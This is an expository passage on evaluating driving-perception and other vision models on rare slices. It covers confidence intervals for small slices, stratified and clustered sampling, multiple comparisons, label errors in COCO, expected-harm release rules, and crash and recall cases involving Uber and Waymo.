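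Reconstruction can also start from a rare scene that someone has filmed. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, turned dashcam videos of American work zones into ROADWork4D, a set of 4,244 scenes from 17 cities. Their method works like this:

1. It finds Google Street View pictures taken near the drive, whose locations are known.
2. It reconstructs the scene from these pictures and the video together, which fixes its scale and position. A single moving camera can't do this alone, because a small scene nearby looks the same as a large one further away.
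3. It detects vehicles, cones and barriers in the video, follows them over time and places them in the 3D scene.
4. It adds a road map from OpenStreetMap and converts everything for nuPlan, a driving simulator.

The researchers replayed each human driver's path in the simulator and scored it to find faulty reconstructions. The drivers had completed the scenes without incident, so a low score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map. The 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 out of 100 became the planning test.

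A planner that combines learning with safety rules scored 57.5, a purely rule-based one 53.0, and three purely learned ones between 17.7 and 32.7. The planners often failed to make the lane changes that temporary layouts required. When the scoring allowed them to use any mapped lane, the best score rose to 68.8. These scores measure only driving decisions, because the simulator gives each planner the positions of the surrounding objects. A car with a high-scoring planner could still crash in a real work zone if its cameras missed a cone.

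The replay check may also remove some of the hardest scenes. If cones send traffic off the mapped road, the driver's path gets a low score even when the reconstruction is perfect. Human drives in nuPlan's set of difficult scenarios score 85 on replay, below the cut-off that Ghosh and colleagues used.

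## How much evidence does a slice result need?

Rare cases are hard to collect, so slices are often small. The hip fracture network found about 34 of 38 subtle fractures, or 89%, but on another 38 it might have found 32 or 36. A slice score therefore needs a range of plausible values, and the right way to compute that range depends on how the evaluator chose the cases and the slice.

### An interval for a small slice

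A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. If p̂ is the observed share of successes in n cases, the textbook interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

For 34 correct out of 38, the standard formula for a 95% interval gives 80% to 99%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this interval often contains the true value less than 95% of the time, and that more data does not reliably help. When the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but 79.2% with 592. If a model gets all 38 cases right, the formula gives a range from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

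For 40 cases or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a very similar one called the Jeffreys interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p instead of p̂. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For the subtle fractures this is (0.945 ± 0.110) / 1.101, or about 76% to 96%. A shortcut is to add two successes and two failures to the data and use the textbook formula, which gives 75% to 96%. Brown and colleagues recommend a general version of this shortcut when there are more than 40 cases.

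The whole interval lies below 98.1%, the network's recall on all fractures. So 38 cases are reasonable evidence that the network does worse on subtle fractures, but they are too few to show whether it misses 4% of them or 24%.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. Comparing two groups takes more cases still, because both scores are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, an evaluator needs roughly

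7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group. That is about 200 per group to distinguish 10% from 20%, and 430 to distinguish 5% from 10%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind, so that users can check before a test whether it is large enough.

### When the model makes no errors

Suppose a model passes every case in a slice. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

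(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect score on 38 cases shows only that the failure rate is probably below 8%.

To bound the failure rate at 1%, an evaluator needs 300 tail cases without a failure. If tail cases make up 0.03% of clips, matching the share of miles that passed Waymo's two filters, the evaluator would need about a million random clips to find 300 of them.

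Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing such a test by getting at least one of the 300 cases wrong. With one failure, a bound of 1% requires about 470 cases in total, and with two failures it requires about 630. The evaluator should decide on the size of the test beforehand, because adding cases after every failure until the bound looks good will produce a bound that is too low.

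### Weighting tail cases back to their real share

Because random sampling finds so few rare cases, evaluators usually oversample them. The raw average over such a test set is not a valid estimate of performance in use, but evaluators can correct it if they know how likely each case was to be included.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, adapt methods from survey research to this problem. Let Z_i be 1 if the model gets case i wrong and 0 otherwise, and let π_i be the chance that case i entered the test from a collection of N cases. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the error rate is

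(1/N) Σ Z_i / π_i,

where the sum runs over the tested cases. A case with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts ten times, because it stands for ten cases in the collection. If the evaluator divides the collection into groups, or strata, and samples at random within each, the formula becomes

θ̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h, with variance Σ W_h² p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / n_h.

Here W_h is the real share of stratum h, p̂_h is the error rate measured in it, and n_h is the number of cases tested. The variance formula assumes that each stratum is much larger than the sample from it.

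Suppose that 1% of a million clips are rare, and an evaluator tests 1,000 rare clips and 1,000 ordinary ones. The model fails on 300 of the rare clips (30%) and 20 of the ordinary ones (2%). The raw error rate is 16%, but the weighted one is

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%.

Its standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.44 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 1.4% to 3.1%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the ordinary clips, because they make up 99% of the total. With the same 2,000 labels, the evaluator could have divided the work differently:

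| How the evaluator samples 2,000 clips | Rare clips | Standard error, all clips | Standard error, rare clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 20 | 0.33 points | 10.2 points |
| To minimise the overall error | 64 | 0.32 points | 5.7 points |
| Half from each stratum | 1,000 | 0.44 points | 1.4 points |

Oversampling greatly improves the estimate for rare clips but makes the overall estimate slightly worse. The middle row uses Neyman allocation, which samples each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. This gives the most precise overall estimate but still includes few rare clips.

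To get precise overall scores from fewer labels, Fogliato and colleagues used the model's confidence scores to predict how likely it was to be right about each image, grouped the images by that likelihood, and sampled from each group. For the same precision as random sampling, this needed about a tenth as many labels on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth as many on a collection of car photographs, but it saved none on a third dataset. The method works best when the predictions are accurate. If a model is confidently wrong about an unusual truck, the truck is grouped with the easy images. In such cases the estimate remains unbiased, but using the confidence scores doesn't make it more precise.

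The weights are often the least reliable part of the calculation. If rare clips were really 2% of the total, the overall error rate in the example would be 2.56% instead of 2.28%. The estimator requires every case to have some chance of selection. If an automatic search can't find a clip, that clip's π_i is zero, and reweighting the other clips can't correct for its absence.

### Frames from the same clip

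All the formulas so far assume independent cases, but successive frames of a video are far from independent. Suppose a test set has ten clips of 30 frames each. A detector misses a pedestrian in every frame of one clip and finds the pedestrians in all the others. It has failed on 30 of 300 frames, and the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 7% to 14%. But the evaluator has seen only one failure in ten situations, which gives an interval of 2% to 40%.

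Most cases lie between these extremes. If each clip has m frames, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same clip, then n frames contain about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0 nothing changes, and with ρ = 1 each clip counts as a single case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors as a sliding scale between the same two extremes. They apply to language tests in which several questions concern one passage of text.

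A common remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict how a scene will develop, has 27,000 trials from only 704 videos, or about 38 per video. If ρ were 0.2, they would be worth about 3,200 independent trials. The study computes its intervals as follows:

1. Draw 704 videos at random from the 704, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
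2. Take every trial from the drawn videos, counting a video's trials twice if it came up twice.
3. Recompute the score.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The wider intervals did not change any of this study's conclusions. They are much more likely to matter in *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding rip currents in beach videos, which has only 71 test videos. *RipBench* also resamples whole videos, because models tend to succeed or fail on an entire video. It compares two models by scoring both on the same resampled videos, so a difficult video counts against both and the difference between their scores is less noisy. The bootstrap measures only how much the results depend on which videos are in the test, so *RipBench* also trained some models three times from different random starting points to measure the effect of chance in training.

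The right unit for resampling may be larger than a clip. If three test cars drove past the same mattress, their clips share the object, the street and probably the light, so they should be resampled together. A researcher with only one long recording can resample blocks of consecutive frames. *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a study on reconstructing moving scenes, does this and reports that its intervals hardly changed as block length varied from 10 to 50 frames. But such an interval covers only variation within that recording, not how results would differ on another street.

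Resampling is also unreliable when there are few clips. In the ten-clip example, about a third of the resamples would leave out the failing clip (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%). If no clip had failed, every resample would give an error rate of zero and the interval would have no width. In that case, the rule of three is a better guide, provided n is the number of clips.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that clustered standard errors are also unreliable in small tests, and proposes modelling the clusters instead. For video, this model would give each clip its own success rate, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution around the overall rate θ. Clips have similar success rates when d is large, but the perception system tends to pass or fail whole clips when d is small. The correlation ρ is 1/(d + 1). Fitting the model gives a range for θ that accounts for differences between clips.

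### The worst of a thousand slices

An interval for a single slice is valid if the evaluator chose the slice before seeing the results. Slice discovery chooses the slice afterward, by examining many slices and reporting the worst.

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% everywhere, and an evaluator scores 1,000 separate slices of 50 cases. The average slice has 5 errors. A given slice has about a 0.1% chance of 13 or more errors, so about one of the 1,000 slices will have that many. The worst slice will therefore typically have about 13 errors, or 26%, and its Wilson interval of 16% to 40% excludes the true rate. About 25 slices will have at least 10 errors, which is significantly worse than the true rate in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The evaluator could write a plausible explanation for each of these results, but they are all due to chance.

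One remedy is to search for slices in one part of the data and test them in another. In the example, 50 new cases from the worst slice would contain about 5 errors, and the apparent weakness would disappear. Even when a weakness is real, the first part tends to exaggerate it, because a slice is more likely to rank at the top if chance has added to its errors. The evaluator should therefore report the error rate from the second part. Each clip also has to stay entirely within one part, or chance errors from the first will recur in the second.

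Real hypotheses often fail this kind of check. Of the 136 hypotheses that Johnson and colleagues could check on new images, only 70 were correct. Some of the failures may be due to chance.

The other remedy is to require stronger evidence from each slice. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 1,000 slices, a result must have less than a 0.005% chance of occurring if nothing is wrong. A slice of 50 cases then needs at least 16 errors to be significant. If its true error rate is 25%, it has only a 16% chance of producing that many. A slice of four cases can't be significant even if the model fails on all of them.

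Two other corrections sort the slices by their p-values, the probabilities of results at least as bad if nothing is wrong:

- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. Like Bonferroni's, it limits the chance of even one false discovery to 5%, but it is slightly more lenient.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/1,000, and reports the first k slices. If the 40th is 0.002 and no later one qualifies, it reports 40 slices. It aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among those reported to 5%, which suits a search whose results someone will check anyway.

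*evalci* offers both and applies them to all the comparisons a user makes, not just the ones the user might want to report. The same principle applies to slices, so an algorithm that examined 100,000 combinations and printed the worst ten has made 100,000 comparisons.

Separating discovery from confirmation reduces the number of tests that need correcting. If the evaluator tests ten slices from the search on 50 new cases each, the Bonferroni threshold falls from 16 errors to 12, and a slice with a true error rate of 25% has a 62% chance of reaching it. This requires another 50 cases per slice, which may not exist for the rarest slices.

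### Borrowing strength from other slices

Instead of treating each slice separately, an evaluator can use the rest of the data to steady a small slice's score. A hierarchical model assumes that the slices' true error rates vary around a common average. In a simple version, the estimate for a slice with x errors in n cases is

(x + m × average) / (n + m),

which is the error rate after adding m imaginary cases at the average rate. The evaluator estimates m from the data. If the slices differ no more than chance would predict, m is very large and every estimate moves close to the average. In the example of 1,000 identical slices, this is exactly right. Even with m = 100, the estimate for the worst slice would fall from 26% to (13 + 10)/150 = 15%.

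The same calculation can hide a real failure. Suppose most slices have error rates near 10%, but the detector misses 12 of 20 wheelchairs. With m = 100, the estimate is (12 + 10)/120 = 18%, although the observed rate is 60%. The calculation pulls the estimate toward 10% because nearly all the slices have similar error rates. With 2,000 wheelchairs and 1,200 misses, the estimate would be 58%, so the distortion is worst for the rarest objects. Evaluators can check the pooled estimate by calculating how likely the observed result would be if the estimate were right. With a true miss rate of 18%, the chance of missing at least 12 of 20 is less than 1 in 20,000, so the pooled estimate is not believable. Evaluators should print the raw counts beside the pooled estimate.

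Regression can pool data across slices more selectively, by using what the slices have in common. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) applies this to groups defined by several personal attributes at once. It reports that regression gives considerably more accurate estimates than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups, and that the estimates are reliable even for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

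For street images, a simple regression might start with a miss rate of 5% and add 5 percentage points for night, 3 for rain and 4 for cyclists. It would predict that the detector misses 17% of cyclists on rainy nights, even if the test set has only ten such images, because it estimates the effect of each condition from thousands of others. But this assumes that the effects add up. If wet reflections and a bicycle lamp together make the detector miss 60% of these cyclists, ten images will barely change the prediction. The evaluator can add a term for the combination, but its value will depend mainly on those ten images.

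### Errors in the labels

Larger samples and separate data don't help if the labels are wrong. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers and gets 45 of the 50 images in a slice right, a true error rate of 10%. If 10 of the labels are wrong, spread evenly across its right and wrong answers, the test will count 9 right answers as errors and 1 wrong answer as correct. The measured error rate is then 13 out of 50, or 26%, the same as for the worst of 1,000 slices. This time new data will seem to confirm the weakness if the new labels come from the same annotators and contain the same mistakes.

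An evaluator who rechecks only the 13 apparent errors will remove the 9 false ones and report 4 errors, or 8%. That is too low because it misses one real error among the images that seemed correct. To find such errors, someone has to relabel a random sample of those images too, preferably without seeing the model's answers.

Hard cases are likely to have more wrong labels, because whatever confuses a model may also confuse an annotator. Some evidence for this comes from Singh, Yadav and colleagues, who re-examined the outlines of objects in COCO for *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024). They found several kinds of error:

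- Annotators had drawn the outlines by clicking points around an object, so the edges were coarse and scissors had no holes in their handles.
- Some outlines of partly hidden objects included whatever was in front of them, and others left it out.
- Some apples and doughnuts had no outline, and some bunches of bananas had one outline for several.
- In 410 cases, two outlines covered nearly the same area, often with different labels, such as "chair" and "couch" for one armchair.

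To correct the validation set, the researchers used SAM, a segmentation model from Meta, to redraw the outlines. They inspected every result and redid nearly 900 by hand. They then added missing objects from LVIS, which covers the same photographs, and from the predictions of detectors trained on LVIS. Finally, they removed duplicates. The corrected set, COCO-ReM, has 40,689 objects, up from 36,781.

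When SAM redrew the outlines, it produced a very large number of poor ones in six classes: beds, bicycles, bowls, dining tables, motorcycles and scissors. Most of these objects have holes or are often partly hidden by something in front of them. The researchers had used COCO's old outlines to guide SAM, and they blame the poor results on COCO's inconsistent treatment of occlusion. This suggests that outline errors are concentrated in difficult objects, but the evidence is indirect and doesn't show how often such objects have the wrong class label.

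All fifty detectors that the researchers tested scored higher on the corrected set, though they had trained on the old outlines. Some also changed places:

| Detector | AP, old outlines | AP, corrected outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade ViTDet-L | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Mask2Former Swin-L | 49.7 | 56.4 |
| OneFormer InternImage-H | 52.0 | 59.7 |

ViTDet draws a box and then an outline within it, while Mask2Former and OneFormer produce outlines without drawing a box first. Singh and colleagues found that the second kind of detector generally improved more when scored on the corrected outlines, and judged by eye that Mask2Former's outlines were sharper than ViTDet's. Under the old labels, these detectors had lost points for being more precise than the annotators. People checked the corrected outlines, but SAM drew most of them, so the new test may still favour detectors whose outlines resemble SAM's.

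The correction matters more to users who need more precision. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Mask2Former's AP was 73.8 with either set of labels. At 0.9, it was 20.1 with the old labels and 36.6 with the corrected ones. A user who only needs to know roughly where an object is would have learned much the same from the old labels.

Despite the average gain, the average AP of four strong detectors fell in 11 of the 80 classes, including bowls, dining tables and scissors. These detectors had learned the annotators' habits from the training set, so they often included the objects on a table in its outline and failed to mark the holes in scissors. The old test had counted these errors as correct because its labels reflected the same habits.

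## When should a failing slice stop a release?

A developer who learns that a new detector misses 20% of some rare kind of object has to decide whether to release it anyway. That decision depends on how often the object turns up and how serious a miss would be, as well as the miss rate.

### Expected harm

The expected harm from a slice, per encounter, is

frequency × failure rate × severity.

Here is the calculation for two slices, with invented numbers:

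| | Frequency | Failure rate | Cost of a failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People lying in the road | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Bins at the kerb | 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.0001 |

The rare slice, people, outweighs the common slice, bins, by 200 to 1. Counting failures alone would rank bins first, because a million encounters produce 100 failures on bins and only 20 on people.

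The test measures only the failure rate, and even that is uncertain on a small slice. The other two inputs, frequency and severity, are usually guesses. Frequencies come from driving logs, and a search of the logs may have missed many of the cases. Severity is a judgment, such as deciding that one injury is as bad as a thousand dented bins. Because the inputs are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If the relative frequency could be wrong by a factor of 3 and the relative severity by a factor of 10, the true ratio is between 7 to 1 and 6,000 to 1, so people in the road still come first. If the calculated ratio were only 5 to 1, errors in the guesses could reverse the order.

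The formula also gives a maximum failure rate for each slice. A developer who accepts an expected harm of 0.001 per encounter from people lying in the road can allow a failure rate of up to 1%, since 0.001 / (1/10,000 × 1,000) = 0.01.

The decision also depends on what happens if the release stops. If the version now in use misses 30% of people lying in the road and the new one misses 20%, stopping the release keeps the worse version in use. A first release has no earlier version, so the comparison is with human drivers or with no service at all.

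### From a miss to a collision

A missed object does not always cause harm. Another sensor may detect it, the car may be about to turn onto another road, or the pedestrian may wait. For a perception test, the formula therefore needs a fourth factor, the chance that a miss leads to harm. We also have to guess this chance, and it varies enormously from one miss to the next.

Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 pedestrians, each visible for three seconds at ten frames a second. The first misses each pedestrian in three scattered frames. The second misses ten pedestrians entirely and finds the others in every frame. Both have a recall of 90% over all frames. Most driving systems use a tracker, a program that follows objects by linking detections over time. A tracker can bridge a gap of a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres, but it cannot follow a pedestrian the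 detector never found. An evaluator should therefore also count the pedestrians who are never detected and measure how late the first detection comes for the others.

Distance matters for a similar reason. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes one second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops within 26 metres. If its detector misses a pedestrian at 100 metres, it has several more seconds to detect her. At 120 km/h the same car needs 103 metres to stop, so the same miss could be fatal. An object's path matters too, because a parked car behind a fence is harmless at any distance.

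### Scores that reflect the task

A score can weight objects by the inverse of their distance. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) includes a version of average precision (AP) that does this. A car at 10 metres then counts ten times as much as one at 100 metres, even if the nearer car is behind a fence.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) instead separates safe errors from unsafe ones. Planners usually keep a safety margin around objects. Under the paper's planning-aware AP, a detection doesn't count as a match if it places the object's nearest surface too far away by more than this margin. If the margin is half a metre and a van is 20 metres ahead, placing the van at 20.8 metres counts as an unsafe error, while placing it at 19.2 metres counts as a safe one because the car would only stop early. This rule is fairer to small objects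 than IoU is, since the same error in metres has the same effect whatever the object's size. But placing objects too close can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

Other metrics, such as the one in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), score detections by their influence on the planner. The evaluator runs the planner once with the correct objects and once with the perception system's output, then compares the two paths. A missed car behind a fence barely changes the path, so it barely affects the score.

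*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) explains geometrically which perception errors matter. The vector μ describes the scene, and ΔU describes how the scene's features favour the planner's best action, such as braking, over an alternative, such as carrying on. The planner brakes if the product ΔU · μ is positive. A perception error Δμ changes this product by ΔU · Δμ, so only the part of the error parallel to ΔU has an effect. The paper calls that part the planning-critical error and the perpendicular part the planning-invariant error. If ΔU = (1, 0) and μ = (2, 5), the product is 2 and the car brakes. An error of (−1, 4) lowers it to 1, and the car still brakes. An error of (−3, 0) is smaller overall but lowers the product to −1, so the car carries on.

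All planner-based scores inherit the planner's faults. Several of the driving models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested hardly reacted to a pedestrian inserted in front of the car. With such a planner, a detector could miss the pedestrian and its score would barely drop. *On Offline Evaluation* compared several metrics with driving results in the CARLA simulator and found that the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines AP with errors in properties such as position and speed, predicted driving performance better than plain AP. It also advises against relying on planner-based metrics alone. I would use planner-based scores to rank the misses on a slice by urgency, and still report the slice's ordinary recall.

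### Three release rules

A developer can turn slice results into a decision in several ways. Suppose that of every 10,000 objects a system meets, 9,500 are ordinary, 400 are heavily hidden pedestrians and 100 are wheelchair users. A miss costs 1 for an ordinary object and 50 for the others. The table gives the recall, in per cent, of the current version and three possible successors:

| | Ordinary | Hidden pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Average | Expected harm |
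|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 95 | 60 | 70 | 93.4 | 9,975 |
| Version 1 | 98 | 62 | 55 | 96.1 | 10,040 |
| Version 2 | 95 | 61 | 68 | 93.4 | 9,875 |
| Version 3 | 94 | 50 | 74 | 92.0 | 11,870 |

If the rule requires an average of at least 95%, only version 1 passes, although it would do slightly more harm than the current version. If every slice must reach at least 60%, only version 2 passes. If the rule forbids any decline in performance on wheelchair users, only version 3 passes, although it would do the most harm of all.

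Requiring a minimum score on each slice protects rare groups better than requiring an average does, but the minimum needs a justification, and a uniform 60% is arbitrary. Limits based on expected harm would be stricter for people in the road than for bins. They may also be too strict to verify, because confirming a very low failure rate takes thousands of cases.

The no-regression rule helps keep old faults from coming back, since a developer can put every past failure in the slice. Taken literally, though, it blocks good versions. If the test contains 100 wheelchair users, a fall in recall from 70% to 68% means two more misses, which could easily be chance. If a new version is exactly as good as the old one, and each of 20 independent slices has an even chance of scoring slightly lower, the chance that none does is about one in a million. The rule therefore needs to allow small drops. It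 also lets a slice with a recall of 40% pass even if it never improves.

I think the best approach combines a minimum score for each slice where a failure could kill someone, a limit on how much performance can decline on known faults, and a comparison of expected harm for everything else.

### When a fixed slice wears out

Any rule that reuses the same slice weakens the test. If 50 trial versions, all with a true miss rate of 10%, are tested on the same 200 cases, each will miss 20 on average. But if their errors are independent, the luckiest version will typically miss only about 11, or 5.5%. A developer who picks that version will report that the miss rate has almost halved, although the true rate is still 10%.

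Developers also look at the failures and collect similar training images. If the slice shows a ladder on a wet road, they add images of ladders and wet roads. The model may then learn to detect that sort of ladder without getting better at detecting fallen cargo in general.

Before any tuning, perhaps 95% of good versions and 10% of bad ones would pass the test, so a pass multiplies the odds that a version is good by 9.5. After a year of tuning, 90% of bad versions may pass too. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence that the version is good.

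Reusing a test set doesn't always lead to overfitting. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set after years of competition, the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the original test set had 50,000 images, and a slice of 200 is far easier to overfit by accident. A developer can keep the old slice to catch returning faults and base the release decision on new cases of the same kind that the people training the model have never seen.

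### A repair tested in two places

*M4World* reports a repair for its extremely rare case, the truck hauling large trees. From behind, branches hide almost all of the truck's body. The researchers adapted a video generator to the few real clips, mixing in an equal share of ordinary driving so that it could still produce normal scenes. They generated 500 ten-second clips of such trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips for training a detector.

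| Training data | Recall on tree-hauling trucks | mAP on the regular test set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, with 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The second column makes this check useful because a detector can find more tree trucks by calling every large clump of leaves a truck, which would raise its score on a test of the target alone. The stable mAP makes widespread damage unlikely, but it could stay stable despite a decline on another rare slice. A regular test set may also contain few scenes that resemble a tree truck, such as a hedge beside a parked trailer.

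The target test has 99 labelled boxes, so the detector went from finding 1 box to finding 69. Since such trucks are scarce, the boxes may show only a few different vehicles, which would be far less evidence than 99 separate trucks. If clips used to train the generator also supplied test boxes, part of the gain comes from memorization. The repaired detector still misses 30 boxes. Whether that should stop a release depends on the other factors in the formula, especially whether the car would detect the truck by some other means, such as lidar, before reaching it.

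### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path. When the system first detected her, the car was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at about 45 mph. Hard braking could have stopped it within about 25 metres.

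The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that it could no longer avoid a collision. It was designed not to use emergency braking when that would only soften the impact, and to rely on the human operator to take over. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

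A slice of people pushing bicycles across the road could have exposed the problem, depending on how the evaluator scored it. A test that accepted any box around the woman would have recorded a success more than five seconds before the crash, but a test that required the label "pedestrian" or compared her predicted path with her real one would have recorded a failure.

Someone would first have had to think of making jaywalking pedestrians a slice. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB as saying that the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Local records might not have prompted anyone to add them. The stretch of road had no pedestrian deaths or injuries in its ten-year crash history, so an estimate of pedestrian harm based on past crashes would have been zero. A one-day count that the city later obtained for the investigators found 66 pedestrians near the site,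 probably more than usual because of a nearby musical event, while about 16,800 northbound vehicles used the road on an average day.

No slice test could have revealed the operator's distraction or the effect of Uber's decision to use one operator instead of two. The Volvo also had its own collision avoidance system, which was designed to switch off during tests of Uber's system.

### Construction zones, floods and a hidden police officer

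*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes more recent failures. It covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, and it lists 13 entries. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Twelve of the 13 entries are from two days, so they may represent only a few distinct scenes.

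The report attributes the May events to failing to recognise the construction zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A perception slice could help separate these explanations. If the system detects the cones and the closed lane in recordings of the events, the fault lies in a stage after perception. A simulator could then replay the scene with and without the other hazard. If the car stays out of the closed lane only when the hazard is absent, the problem is how it sets priorities, and training it on more pictures of cones won't fix that.

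By 29 June, Waymo had updated every driverless vehicle, changing both recognition and priorities. In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then issued a new recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. These accounts don't establish whether the November incident came from the earlier fault or a different one. Either way, a version that passed a test built only from the April and May scenes could still have failed in November.

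NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, in which perception worked. An empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, judged that it might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. This would have counted as a success on a slice of flooded roads scored on detection. The school bus recall was similar. The cars in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) had already stopped or were stopping for the bus. After the flood, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix. Such restrictions are an alternative to stopping a whole release, as long as the car or its operators can tell when the excluded conditions apply.

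The second November recall concerns an officer directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then had a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A test on single frames would miss this failure, because "no officer visible" is the correct answer for a frame in which the officer is hidden. The evaluator needs a slice of whole sequences, scored on whether the car still obeys the officer's last signal.

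### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when an algorithm can't handle a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk meets criteria they have set. The standard doesn't prescribe a minimum recall for pedestrians or any other slice, so developers have to choose and defend their own minimums.

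In draft guidance on AI in medical devices published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended reporting performance separately by characteristics such as age, sex, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. The draft may change, and even final FDA guidance is generally not binding. The FDA's older guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images also addresses tests that become less reliable with reuse. It advises companies that reuse test cases to limit how often they use each one and to keep the results for individual cases from the algorithm's developers.

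Following such a list of subgroups might not have exposed the classifier that missed collapsed lungs in patients who had not been treated with a chest drain. A company could have reported its results by age, sex, hospital and X-ray machine without separating treated patients from untreated ones.
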